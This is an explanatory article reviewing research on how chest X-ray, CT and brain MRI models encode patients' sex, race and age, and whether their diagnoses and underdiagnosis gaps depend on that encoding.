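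Principal components are ordered by how much the representation varies along them, but the final layer need not weight them in that order. In the four-shape example, the shape direction has only a ninth of the colour direction's variance, but a final layer could compensate by giving it a large weight. Race could therefore affect a diagnosis through a direction with little variance, or through small contributions from hundreds of unplotted directions.

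### Brain scans with a planted clue

Synthetic images let researchers compare the same patients with and without a given attribute, which is never possible with hospital data. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, generated 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain, based on differences among 50 real MRI scans. Each synthetic brain had its own overall shape, and 1,000 of them also had a "disease", a deformation of the left insular cortex.

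The researchers then added a deformation in a different region to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. It represented membership of a patient group but did not imitate any real group. They made three versions of the dataset with the same brains: one without this deformation, one with it next to the diseased region, and one with it on the other side of the brain. They trained a small network on each version to detect the disease, repeating the training five times from different random weights.

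| | No clue | Clue near the disease | Clue far from the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease caught, clue group | 85% | 94% | 90% |
| Disease caught, other group | 86% | 74% | 73% |
| Wrongly flagged, clue group | 15% | 27% | 19% |
| Wrongly flagged, other group | 16% | 8% | 9% |

The version with no clue used the same brains in the same two groups, but nothing in the scans distinguished the groups, and the network treated them nearly alike. Adding the clue made the network flag the clue group more often and the other group less often, whether or not the brain was diseased. Because nothing else in the scans had changed, the clue must have caused the difference.

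The networks must therefore have encoded the clue. As a step towards removing it, Stanley and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the clue from the frozen backbone. They report that after the removal, prediction fell to chance. Heat maps also highlighted both the diseased region and the region with the clue.

These networks started from random weights, so the information could not have come from pretraining on everyday photographs. But it may not have come from disease training either, because an untrained network passes on some information about race and sex in X-rays and may also pass on information about a deformed brain region. Probing an untrained network would have settled this, but Stanley and colleagues don't report doing so.

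The planted clue was also much more predictive than race is in hospital data. On its own, it predicts the disease with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for predicting effusion from race in MIMIC-CXR. The experiment therefore shows that a network will use a strongly predictive shortcut, but it gives little idea of how much a network would rely on a weak one.

The 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* points out that this method can produce only local deformations and artificial changes in brightness, while real images can contain many interacting biases. Stanley and colleagues likewise say that their results are unlikely to carry over directly to models trained on real data.

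One compromise is to plant a clue in real images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes this approach in CheXpert X-rays and photographs of skin. The researchers added either noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position. They also varied how closely the clue matched the diagnosis, so the same method could test clues as weakly linked to the diagnosis as race is. However, a square is much simpler than whatever reveals race in an X-ray.

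*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024), another study of synthetic brain MRI, most directly tests whether a model uses the information it encodes. It measured how strongly each layer of a disease classifier encoded the disease and the planted clues, some of which changed the brain's shape and others its brightness. The classifier encoded the clues throughout its layers, but encoding a clue more strongly did not necessarily lead it to use that clue as a shortcut. When a dataset contained several clues, those based on brightness influenced shortcut learning more than those based on shape.

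If the same is true of chest X-rays, a probe's AUROC is a poor guide to which attribute a diagnosis depends on more. Probing a disease detector gives an AUROC of 0.93 for sex and 0.79 for race, but that difference is no reason to expect its diagnoses to depend more on sex.

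## How strongly do general-purpose pretrained models encode sex and race?

Developers increasingly build disease detectors on *foundation models*, networks pretrained on large, broad datasets for reuse in many tasks. Chest X-ray foundation models encode sex strongly and race moderately. The best probe tried on each model predicted sex with an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00, and race with an AUROC mostly between 0.67 and 0.82. Results are similar for networks trained to detect disease, about 0.93 for sex and 0.79 for race, so general-purpose training doesn't clearly make race easier to predict.

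The choice of probe can matter more than the choice of model. For one foundation model, the AUROC for sex was 0.59 with a linear probe and 0.94 with a small neural network.

### Training on labels, images or reports

Some foundation models, such as Google's CXR Foundation, learn from labels. Google trained the model on everyday photographs, then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, which software had labelled as normal or abnormal from the radiologists' reports. Training on the X-rays used *supervised contrastive learning*, which moves the representations of images with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart.

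Other models learn from images alone. DINOv2 learns from everyday pictures, and RAD-DINO from medical scans. The training program makes several copies of each image, cropped and altered in different ways, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives matching outputs for copies of the same image. Safeguards stop the network from giving every image the same output.

Models based on CLIP, which OpenAI developed for captioned pictures, learn from X-rays paired with their written reports. One network represents the X-ray, another represents the report, and a score s_ij measures how similar X-ray i is to report j. In a batch of N pairs, the penalty for X-ray i is

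−log[e^(s_ii) / (e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_iN))].

This is the same penalty that a race probe uses, with reports in place of racial groups. To lower it, the network has to match each X-ray to its own report.

Encoding anything that narrows the choice of report therefore lowers the penalty. Suppose a batch has four pairs, and a woman's X-ray scores 2 against her own report and 0 against the other three. Her report gets a probability of 0.71, and the penalty is 0.34. If two of the other reports are clearly about men, a network that encodes sex can lower their scores to −2, which raises her report's probability to 0.85 and reduces the penalty to 0.16.

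Training on a single disease label encourages a model to encode sex only as far as sex helps predict that disease. Training on radiology reports would probably strengthen the encoding of race less than that of sex, because radiologists can barely tell race from an X-ray and so are unlikely to write much that indicates it.

### A foundation model and a disease detector

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues compared CXR Foundation with a DenseNet-121 trained to detect disease, using 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 patients. They had probed the same DenseNet-121 for sex and race in their earlier study. At the time, outsiders could send images to CXR Foundation and get representations back, but they could not see or change its weights. Google now lists the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

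The researchers again used principal component analysis on 3,000 test X-rays, 1,000 from each racial group, and examined four components. Men and women differed significantly along all four in CXR Foundation, but along none in the disease detector. Asian and Black patients differed along all four in CXR Foundation and along two in the detector.

Across the first three components, which mainly reflect disease, 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race showed a significant difference in CXR Foundation, compared with 4 of 12 in the detector. These components accounted for 37% of the variance in CXR Foundation and more than 53% in the detector, so more of what CXR Foundation represents may be unrelated to disease.

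Glocker and colleagues conclude that the foundation model, CXR Foundation, encodes sex and race more strongly than their own disease detector. But their test measures how prominent an attribute is, which can differ from how easily a probe can predict it. For example, a probe had predicted sex from the disease detector with an AUROC above 0.9, even though sex was less prominent there. They don't report a probe on CXR Foundation, so the comparison doesn't show which model makes sex or race easier to predict.

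They also compared how well the models detect disease in each group. They trained three classifiers on CXR Foundation's frozen representation: a single layer, and small networks with three and five hidden layers. They then calculated *Youden's J* (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) at a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%.

For "no finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the classifier's average across subgroups. For effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. If the average J were 0.60, a J 11% lower would be 0.53. These gaps were substantially larger than the DenseNet-121's. All three classifiers also did worse than the DenseNet-121 overall, and much worse at detecting an enlarged heart in every subgroup.

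Stronger encoding of sex and race might have caused the larger gaps, but the models differ in other ways too. The DenseNet-121's backbone was trained on CheXpert, while CXR Foundation's stayed frozen. More than 700,000 of CXR Foundation's training X-rays came from India, so probably few of its training patients were Black. Glocker and colleagues mention the frozen backbone and the Indian data as possible contributors, but say they could not identify the exact cause.

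Foundation models don't always have larger gaps between patient groups. Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a disease-trained DenseNet with CheXzero, a CLIP-based model trained on the X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR. The two were about equally good at identifying "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, with AUROCs of 0.84 for the DenseNet and 0.85 for CheXzero. CheXzero's gaps were smaller than the DenseNet's on that dataset, but generally larger on four datasets from other hospitals.

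### A probe and three radiologists

In the same study, three radiologists judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 MIMIC-CXR X-rays, with equal numbers from each sex, age group and racial category. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on CheXzero's frozen representation to compare the model with the radiologists.

| Attribute | CheXzero's probe (AUROC) | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.92 | Relatively high |
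| Aged 18 to 40 | 0.94 | Much lower than for sex |
| Black | 0.78 | Marginally better than guessing |
| Black and female | 0.83 | Similar pattern |

The article shows the radiologists' AUROCs only in a chart, so the last column follows its description of them.

The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe learned the task from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice or feedback. The radiologists also had to choose one label for each attribute, while the probe gave scores that could rank patients by how likely each label was. If the probe's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, forcing it to answer yes or no would lower its AUROC for Black patients from 0.78 to about 0.71. That is still well above chance, so the probe's advantage on race is probably real. It is unknown how much of that advantage would remain if radiologists trained for the task.

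The probe's figures may also be less precise than reported. If there were 120 X-rays from each of the four racial categories, an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients would normally have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.83. The article reports 0.77 to 0.78, so either the interval is too narrow or it was calculated from more than 480 X-rays.

Yang and colleagues also read these attributes from CheXzero without training a probe. CheXzero can compare an X-ray with any sentence, so they checked whether each image more closely matched statements such as "The patient's gender is female" or "The patient's gender is male". The AUROCs were lower than the probe's but better than chance for most groups, so the model links some of what it encodes to ordinary words for sex, age and race. Some of those links may come from OpenAI's original CLIP, since CheXzero's training started from its weights.

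CheXzero also underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients more often than others. The researchers suggest that the model's encoding of these attributes might explain the disparity, but a probe alone can't show that it does.

### Six models and three probes

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 8,950 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They first used principal component analysis to plot the models' representations in two dimensions, coloured the points by sex, race or age, and saw no clear grouping. They then split the X-rays by patient into training, tuning and testing sets and tried three kinds of probe.

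The *linear* probe is the usual weighted sum. The *nearest-neighbour* probe finds the training X-rays with the most similar representations and predicts from their labels. The third probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which calculates several weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to each, such as replacing negative values with zero, and then combines the results. The table shows the average AUROCs.

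| Model | Sex: linear | Sex: neighbours | Sex: network | Race: linear | Race: neighbours | Race: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
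| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

All of these models encode race clearly enough for the small network to detect it, though nearest neighbours barely detects it in most of them.

Nearest-neighbour probes can fail because similarity depends on the whole representation, most of which may reflect attributes other than the one being probed. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, every point's nearest neighbour has the same colour but the other shape. The blue cross at (2, 1), for instance, is closest to the blue circle at (1, 2). A probe that copied the nearest neighbour's label would therefore get every shape wrong, even though a linear probe gets them all right.

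A linear probe can also miss a group difference that the representations encode. Suppose group A's patients are split evenly between the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum gives the two points in each group opposite scores, so its AUROC is always 0.5. A small network can add max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), which gives 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B.

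The low linear scores seem more likely to mean that some of the probes were poorly fitted than that some of these models encode sex and race in this tangled way. On CheXzero, Sourget and colleagues got an AUROC for sex of 0.75 with a linear probe and 0.93 with a small network. Yang and colleagues got 0.92 from the same model with a linear probe, so a weighted sum can extract nearly all of what the small network found. However, Yang and colleagues used the representation from the model's second-to-last layer, where sex may be easier to read.

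Non-linear probes also have little advantage on other models. Askari and Golnari compared linear probes with small neural networks on BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. The AUROCs for sex and race differed by at most about 0.02, and the network did not always score higher. A small network can do almost anything a linear probe can, so when it scores lower, as it does for race on CXR-CLIP, the likely reasons are imperfect training and chance.

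Which probe is more informative depends on how developers will use the model. If they add a single layer to detect disease, a well-fitted linear probe is the right test. If they add a small network, as Glocker and colleagues did with CXR Foundation, that network could also use information that a linear probe misses.

A model can encode sex and race well even if it detects disease poorly. Sourget and colleagues had each model detect six conditions by comparing X-rays with short phrases. CXR-CLIP was among the best models for predicting sex and race, but its average AUROC for detecting the conditions was 0.54, close to guessing. The phrases may have been a poor fit for CXR-CLIP, and a classifier trained on its representation might detect disease better.

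Gaps in disease detection between groups did not closely match how strongly the models encoded each attribute either. The gaps were clearest between age groups and smaller between the sexes and most racial groups. Detection was often much better or worse for Asian patients than for others, but the data included few Asian patients with each condition.

### Information spread across the representation

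Deleting a few of the numbers in a representation is unlikely to hide a patient's sex or race. Sourget and colleagues compared the average value of each number between every pair of patient groups and found small differences spread over many of the numbers.

In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict patients' characteristics from the representations of CXR Foundation, which have 1,376 numbers, and BiomedCLIP, which have 512. They ranked the numbers by how much a slight change in each would affect the prediction, deleted the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and retrained the networks on the rest. Even with half the numbers deleted, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01. Predictions of age, ethnicity, insurance and disease also hardly changed.

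That is a smaller drop than we would expect if each number carried a separate clue. Askari and Golnari predicted sex from BiomedCLIP with an AUROC of 0.89. Under the bell-curve formula for combining independent, equally strong clues, losing half of them would reduce this to about 0.81, and losing the more informative half of a set of unequal clues would reduce it further. Many of the numbers must therefore carry overlapping information about sex, so the rest can make up for the missing ones.

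Santos and colleagues used X-rays from both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and found that classifiers could reliably infer all four characteristics, including insurance. A classifier that can estimate age can make a fair guess at insurance, because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over in the United States. The team's conference poster reports changes in the AUROC after deletion but not the original values, so we can learn more from the study about how the information is spread out than about how much there is.

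### Comparing the scores

The next table compares CheXzero with three models that Askari and Golnari probed and with the disease-trained DenseNet-121 from Glocker and colleagues' earlier study. All probes are linear unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Learned from | Tested by | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero | X-rays and reports | Yang and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| CheXzero | X-rays and reports | Sourget and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.66 |
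| CheXzero, small network | X-rays and reports | Sourget and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images and text | Askari and Golnari | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images alone | Askari and Golnari | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| RAD-DINO | Medical scans alone | Askari and Golnari | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DenseNet-121 | Photographs, then disease labels | Glocker and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The three models that Askari and Golnari tested are the easiest to compare, because all three were tested on the same patients with the same probe. The two that learned from images alone scored highest. This fits Glocker and colleagues' prediction that such training would group people who look alike, and so form clusters by sex and possibly by race. But the third model, BiomedCLIP, also has a shorter representation (512 numbers against 768), and three models are too few to separate the effect of the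 training method from that of other differences.

DINOv2 was built for everyday pictures, so its score shows that a model can encode sex and race from X-rays without medical training, as the photograph network in the previous section did. Kim and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90 for race across six models, four of which were trained on everyday images.

Other rows are harder to compare, partly because the studies tested different racial classifications. Yang and colleagues' score of 0.78 is for separating Black patients from everyone else, while Kim and colleagues separated Black patients from White ones only. Askari and Golnari averaged the scores for several racial groups, and such an average can be low because one group is hard to identify, even if the model separates the others well.

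The choice of patients also affects the results. Yang and colleagues balanced their X-rays by sex, age and race, which limits how much age and sex can help a probe predict race. The other studies mostly kept the hospital's mix of patients. Askari and Golnari averaged the representations of each patient's X-rays, about three per patient in CheXpert. Averaging cancels some of the variation between images and probably raises the AUROC, as averaging the slices of a CT scan did for Gichoya and colleagues.

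The probes were also trained on different amounts of data. Glocker and colleagues trained theirs on 76,205 X-rays, while Sourget and colleagues split 8,950 between training, tuning and testing. Some models had also been trained on X-rays from the same hospital as the test images. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, and RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so their scores might be lower on X-rays from other hospitals.

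### Chest CT

Foundation models for CT scans also encode sex and race. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) used a frozen model's representations of 3D chest scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study, to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.998 and race with an AUROC of 0.878. The result for race is less certain because about 94% of the patients were White.

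The network that Gichoya and colleagues trained to predict race reached 0.96 on scans from the same trial, but it only had to distinguish Black patients from White patients, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a model not trained to predict race seems to retain much of the information about race in a CT scan.

More recent work on chest CT has measured performance gaps instead of encoding. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* (2026) tested MedImageInsight, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP on diagnosing blood clots and predicting patients' later outcomes from scans of the arteries in the lungs. Underdiagnosis rates were 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% for those aged 75 to 90. In all eight tasks, the age gap was larger than the gaps by race, ethnicity or gender.

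## Do disease predictions depend on the encoded information?

Disease predictions sometimes depend on the encoded information, though the effect on overall accuracy seems small in ordinary chest X-ray networks. One team varied how strongly its networks encoded age or race, and for some diseases, the networks that encoded the attribute more strongly had errors spread less evenly across patient groups. Another team subtracted race from the representations of six general-purpose models, and the AUROC for disease fell by only 0.0015. These results are compatible, because a network's errors can shift from one group of patients to another while its overall accuracy stays almost the same.

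### Who gets a false all-clear?

The worry that disease predictions depend on encoded sex and race comes largely from a study of errors, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and on all three combined, which total 707,626 X-rays. They then compared how often the networks underdiagnosed each group, meaning how often they wrongly cleared sick patients. They consider underdiagnosis worse than naming the wrong disease, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, while a wrongly cleared patient may go to the back of the queue.

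The study had data on race and insurance only for MIMIC-CXR. In that dataset, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the test set included few patients over 80, and the hospital admits only people whose illness its researchers are studying.

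Newer models show similar gaps. In their 2025 study of CheXzero, Yang and colleagues found that the model's underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured the opposite error, in which a network calls a clear X-ray abnormal. The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer of these errors. If their X-rays were simply harder to read, both kinds of error should have been more common. The researchers conclude that the networks selectively underdiagnose these groups.

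A network that used race as a shortcut would produce this pattern. In MIMIC-CXR, the "no finding" label is more common among Black patients, so a network that detected race could improve its accuracy by predicting "no finding" more often for them. But a network that ignored race would produce the same pattern if Black patients' abnormalities tended to be milder or harder to see.

Which group does worse also depends on the measure. Suppose a network labels as healthy 90 of 300 young patients who are ill and 560 of 700 who are not. Among old patients, it labels as healthy 120 of 800 who are ill and 140 of 200 who are not. The underdiagnosis rate is 30% for the young and 15% for the old. Yet only 14% of the young patients labeled healthy are ill, compared with 46% of the old ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data, where a healthy label tended to be more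 reliable for women and younger patients.

### Matching the patients

Glocker and colleagues argued that these comparisons do not separate differences between patients from bias in the network. The table shows how their networks' error rates changed when the researchers resampled the test X-rays, with repeats allowed, so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease.

| | White | Asian | Black |
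|---|---|---|---|
| **CheXpert** | | | |
| Wrongly classified as "no finding" | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Effusions caught | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |
| Wrongly flagged for effusion | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| **MIMIC-CXR** | | | |
| Wrongly classified as "no finding" | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Effusions caught | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |
| Wrongly flagged for effusion | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

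When patients were matched by age and disease, the gap between Black and White patients for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and almost disappeared in MIMIC-CXR. A network could still use race after this matching, so the gaps should have remained if race had caused them directly. Most of the difference in underdiagnosis therefore seems to come from the patients' ages and diseases.

The counts in the article suggest one way this could happen. Among MIMIC-CXR test X-rays without the "no finding" label, 38% of those from White patients showed an effusion, compared with 26% of those from Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were under-represented among the cases their networks missed, while lung lesions were over-represented. A network might wrongly clear 10% of X-rays with an effusion and 30% of other abnormal X-rays, whatever the patient's race. It would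 then underdiagnose 22% of White patients and 25% of Black patients without using race.

Resampling can also create performance gaps. When researchers resampled the CheXpert test set to match the racial groups but not the sexes, Youden's J for "no finding" went from 0.59 for both sexes to 0.58 for women and 0.62 for men.

The differences for effusion mostly remained after matching. In CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, so the network was slightly worse at telling which Black patients had an effusion. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, but the network still flagged Black patients less often, whether or not they had an effusion.

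Smaller effusions in Black patients could explain why the network detected fewer of them, but not why it also produced fewer false positives. Using race as a shortcut would explain both, because effusions are less common among Black patients in the training data. Both could also be explained if Black patients had fewer other conditions that look like an effusion.

Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's X-rays to find out whether the training data caused the gaps. The gaps barely changed. On MIMIC-CXR, for example, the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients was 25% whichever hospital supplied the training data. The researchers suggest that the gaps come from the test patients and not from a bias in the networks.

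However, effusion is less common and "no finding" more common among Black patients at both hospitals, so a network could learn the same race shortcut at either one and use it at the other. A more informative test would use the disease detector that the researchers trained on White patients alone, which could not have learned that effusions are rarer in Black patients. If it also flagged Black patients less often, a learned link between race and effusion could not be the cause. The article's main text doesn't report that network's error rates.

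More recently, Lotfinia and colleagues compared patient groups on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and they also conclude in their title that differences by race and gender "arise at the shared decision threshold". But a shared threshold alone doesn't explain why one group's scores are lower.

### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

If disease predictions depend on an attribute, models that encode it more strongly might perform less equally across groups. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this by training many versions of the same disease detector with different settings. For each version, they measured how well a probe predicted an attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between two groups. They compared Black with White patients, women with men, patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, and Black women with White men.

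They report five correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Network trained to detect | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, and Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging AI uses demographic shortcuts. But they acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it, and a correlation between encoding and gaps can arise in other ways.

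A training setting that lets a network extract more detail from X-rays may make age easier to read from the network and also change which diseases it misses. The "no finding" label is itself a clue to age, so a network that learns this label better will tend to encode age better too. Yang and colleagues excluded networks with an AUROC for disease below 0.7, but the remaining networks could still differ widely in quality. They don't report whether the correlations hold among networks that detect disease equally well.

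Thresholds are another possible cause. For each set of models, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score. If a threshold produces few errors of one kind overall, the gap in that error rate between two large groups has to be small, even if the network uses the attribute. If the settings that strengthen encoding also lead to thresholds that miss more disease, the gap will grow with the encoding.

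Although the study includes 3,456 models, each correlation appears to come from only about 24 to 34 of them, judging by the p-values. That would fit the 36 ordinary detectors trained for each disease and attribute, minus those excluded for poor performance. The correlations also cover only five of the 16 possible pairs of disease and attribute.

Within a single model, however, the most strongly encoded attribute can have the smallest performance gap. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray diagnosis, a probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. The performance gaps were in the opposite order, at 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. The study measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which tends to be higher when a disease is more common. Disease was about equally common in men and women but varied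 with age and race, which may explain much of the difference between the gaps.

### Turning the encoding up and down

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by deliberately changing the encoding. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this mainly for age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They chose age because it affects the risk of many diseases, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is using age legitimately or as a shortcut.

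Their network had one backbone and two final layers, one for disease and one for age. In ordinary training, the errors of both layers would adjust the backbone. Brown and colleagues multiplied the adjustment from the age layer by a number λ, so that each weight w in the backbone changed in proportion to

−(∂L_disease/∂w + λ ∂L_age/∂w),

where L_disease and L_age are the penalties for wrong answers about disease and age. If λ is positive, the backbone learns to make age easier to predict. If λ is zero, the age layer has no influence and the backbone is that of an ordinary disease detector. If λ is negative, the backbone learns to make age harder to predict.

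They trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, 125 in all, then froze each backbone and trained a probe to predict age from it. For effusion in the NIH collection, the probe on an ordinary detector was wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age. Changing λ produced networks with probe errors across most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

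To measure unfairness, they fitted one curve showing how the true positive rate changed with age and another for the false positive rate, then averaged the steepness of the two. This measure, which they call *separation*, is 0 if neither rate changes with age. A value of 0.02 means the odds of a positive result change by about 22% for every ten years of age.

They repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the training data. They made a "biased" version by discarding mostly older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one, which made age a better clue to whether a patient had an effusion. They made a "balanced" version by discarding patients until those with and without an effusion had similar ages. A positive correlation in the table means that networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

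| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without an effusion | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | AUROC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Close to none | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | 0.901 |

The networks therefore depended on age most when age was most useful for predicting the label. Even the three-year difference in the original data produced a weak relationship.

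The experiment also shows that how strongly a network encodes age indicates little, by itself, about how much its errors depend on age. Brown and colleagues selected networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The odds of a positive result changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

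The clearest counterexample is a skin disease classifier that encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older people. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. Yet changing how the classifier encoded age had no clear effect on this unfairness (correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). The classifier may have done worse on older patients because acne looks different in them, or because the training data included too few examples.

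Brown and colleagues applied the same method to race, using CheXpert X-rays of Black and White patients and networks trained to detect an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have error rates that differed more between the two groups (a correlation of 0.47 across 123 networks). This is the most direct evidence that race can affect a diagnosis from real chest X-rays. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary detector and just as accurate.

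The result doesn't show how much an ordinary detector uses race. Many of the 123 networks had received extra training to encode race, and they may account for much of the correlation. This may matter because the error rates of Glocker and colleagues' joint network for Black patients shifted when training made race more prominent. The correlation also measures how consistently unfairness rises with encoding, not how much it rises. Brown and colleagues say their method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength.

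Changing λ may also change what the network encodes besides the targeted attribute. A backbone trained to encode age less may also lose signs of disease that become more common with age, such as a widened aorta. In the original effusion data, networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also less accurate. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. They let users decide how much improvement is considerable.

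### Subtracting an attribute from the representation

Kim and colleagues measured dependence more directly, by removing an attribute and checking whether disease detection got worse. They used 230,697 frontal X-rays of 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR and tested 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 conditions from the patients' medical records, such as heart failure and diabetes. They removed one attribute at a time for each pairing of six frozen models with ten X-ray findings, which gave 1,440 combinations.

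The method, called *residualisation*, has four steps:

1. For each number in the representation, fit a linear formula that predicts it from the attribute.
2. Subtract the prediction from the number, leaving the part that the attribute doesn't explain (the *residual*).
3. Train a new final layer to detect the finding from the residuals.
4. Subtract its AUROC from that of a final layer trained on the original representation. The difference is the dependence.

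When the attribute has two categories, the formula predicts the average for each category. Suppose one number in the representation averages 0.5 in women and −0.5 in men. A woman with a value of 0.9 and a man with a value of −0.1 both get a residual of 0.4, because each is 0.4 above the average for their sex. The residuals have the same average in women and men, so a linear probe can no longer use a difference in averages to predict sex. Differences among women and among men remain.

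The table shows some of the results, averaged over models and findings. For race, the researchers compared only Black and White patients.

| Attribute removed | Probe's AUROC for the attribute | Typical odds ratio with the findings | AUROC lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | – | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 1.33 | 0.009 |
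| Race | 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.10 | under 0.001 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | 1.12 | under 0.001 |

Removing information about heart failure worsened disease predictions the most, even though heart failure was harder to predict than either sex or race. Race ranked fourteenth of the 24 attributes by how much its removal worsened predictions. The ranking was nearly the same in all six models, although some were trained on everyday pictures and others on medical images.

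### What odds ratios explain

An *odds ratio* measures how closely two characteristics go together. Suppose 60 of 100 X-rays from patients with heart failure show an effusion and 40 do not, so the odds of an effusion are 60/40, or 1.5. Among 100 X-rays from other patients, 30 show an effusion and 70 do not, so the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.43, or 3.5. A ratio of 1 means the two characteristics are unrelated.

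Kim and colleagues took the logarithm of each odds ratio and ignored its sign, so that ratios of 2 and ½ count as equally strong. The table converts the average logarithm back into a ratio. The size of the logarithm explained 51% of the variation in dependence across the 1,440 combinations, and adding the strength of encoding explained less than one further percentage point. A model's predictions therefore depended mainly on the attributes that were associated with the findings, not on those it encoded best.

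The relationship helps explain why heart failure ranks first. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, and the models had to detect both findings. Removing "heart failure" from the representation removes some of the visible evidence for them. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the odds ratio and the dependence as two results of the same overlap, without saying that one causes the other.

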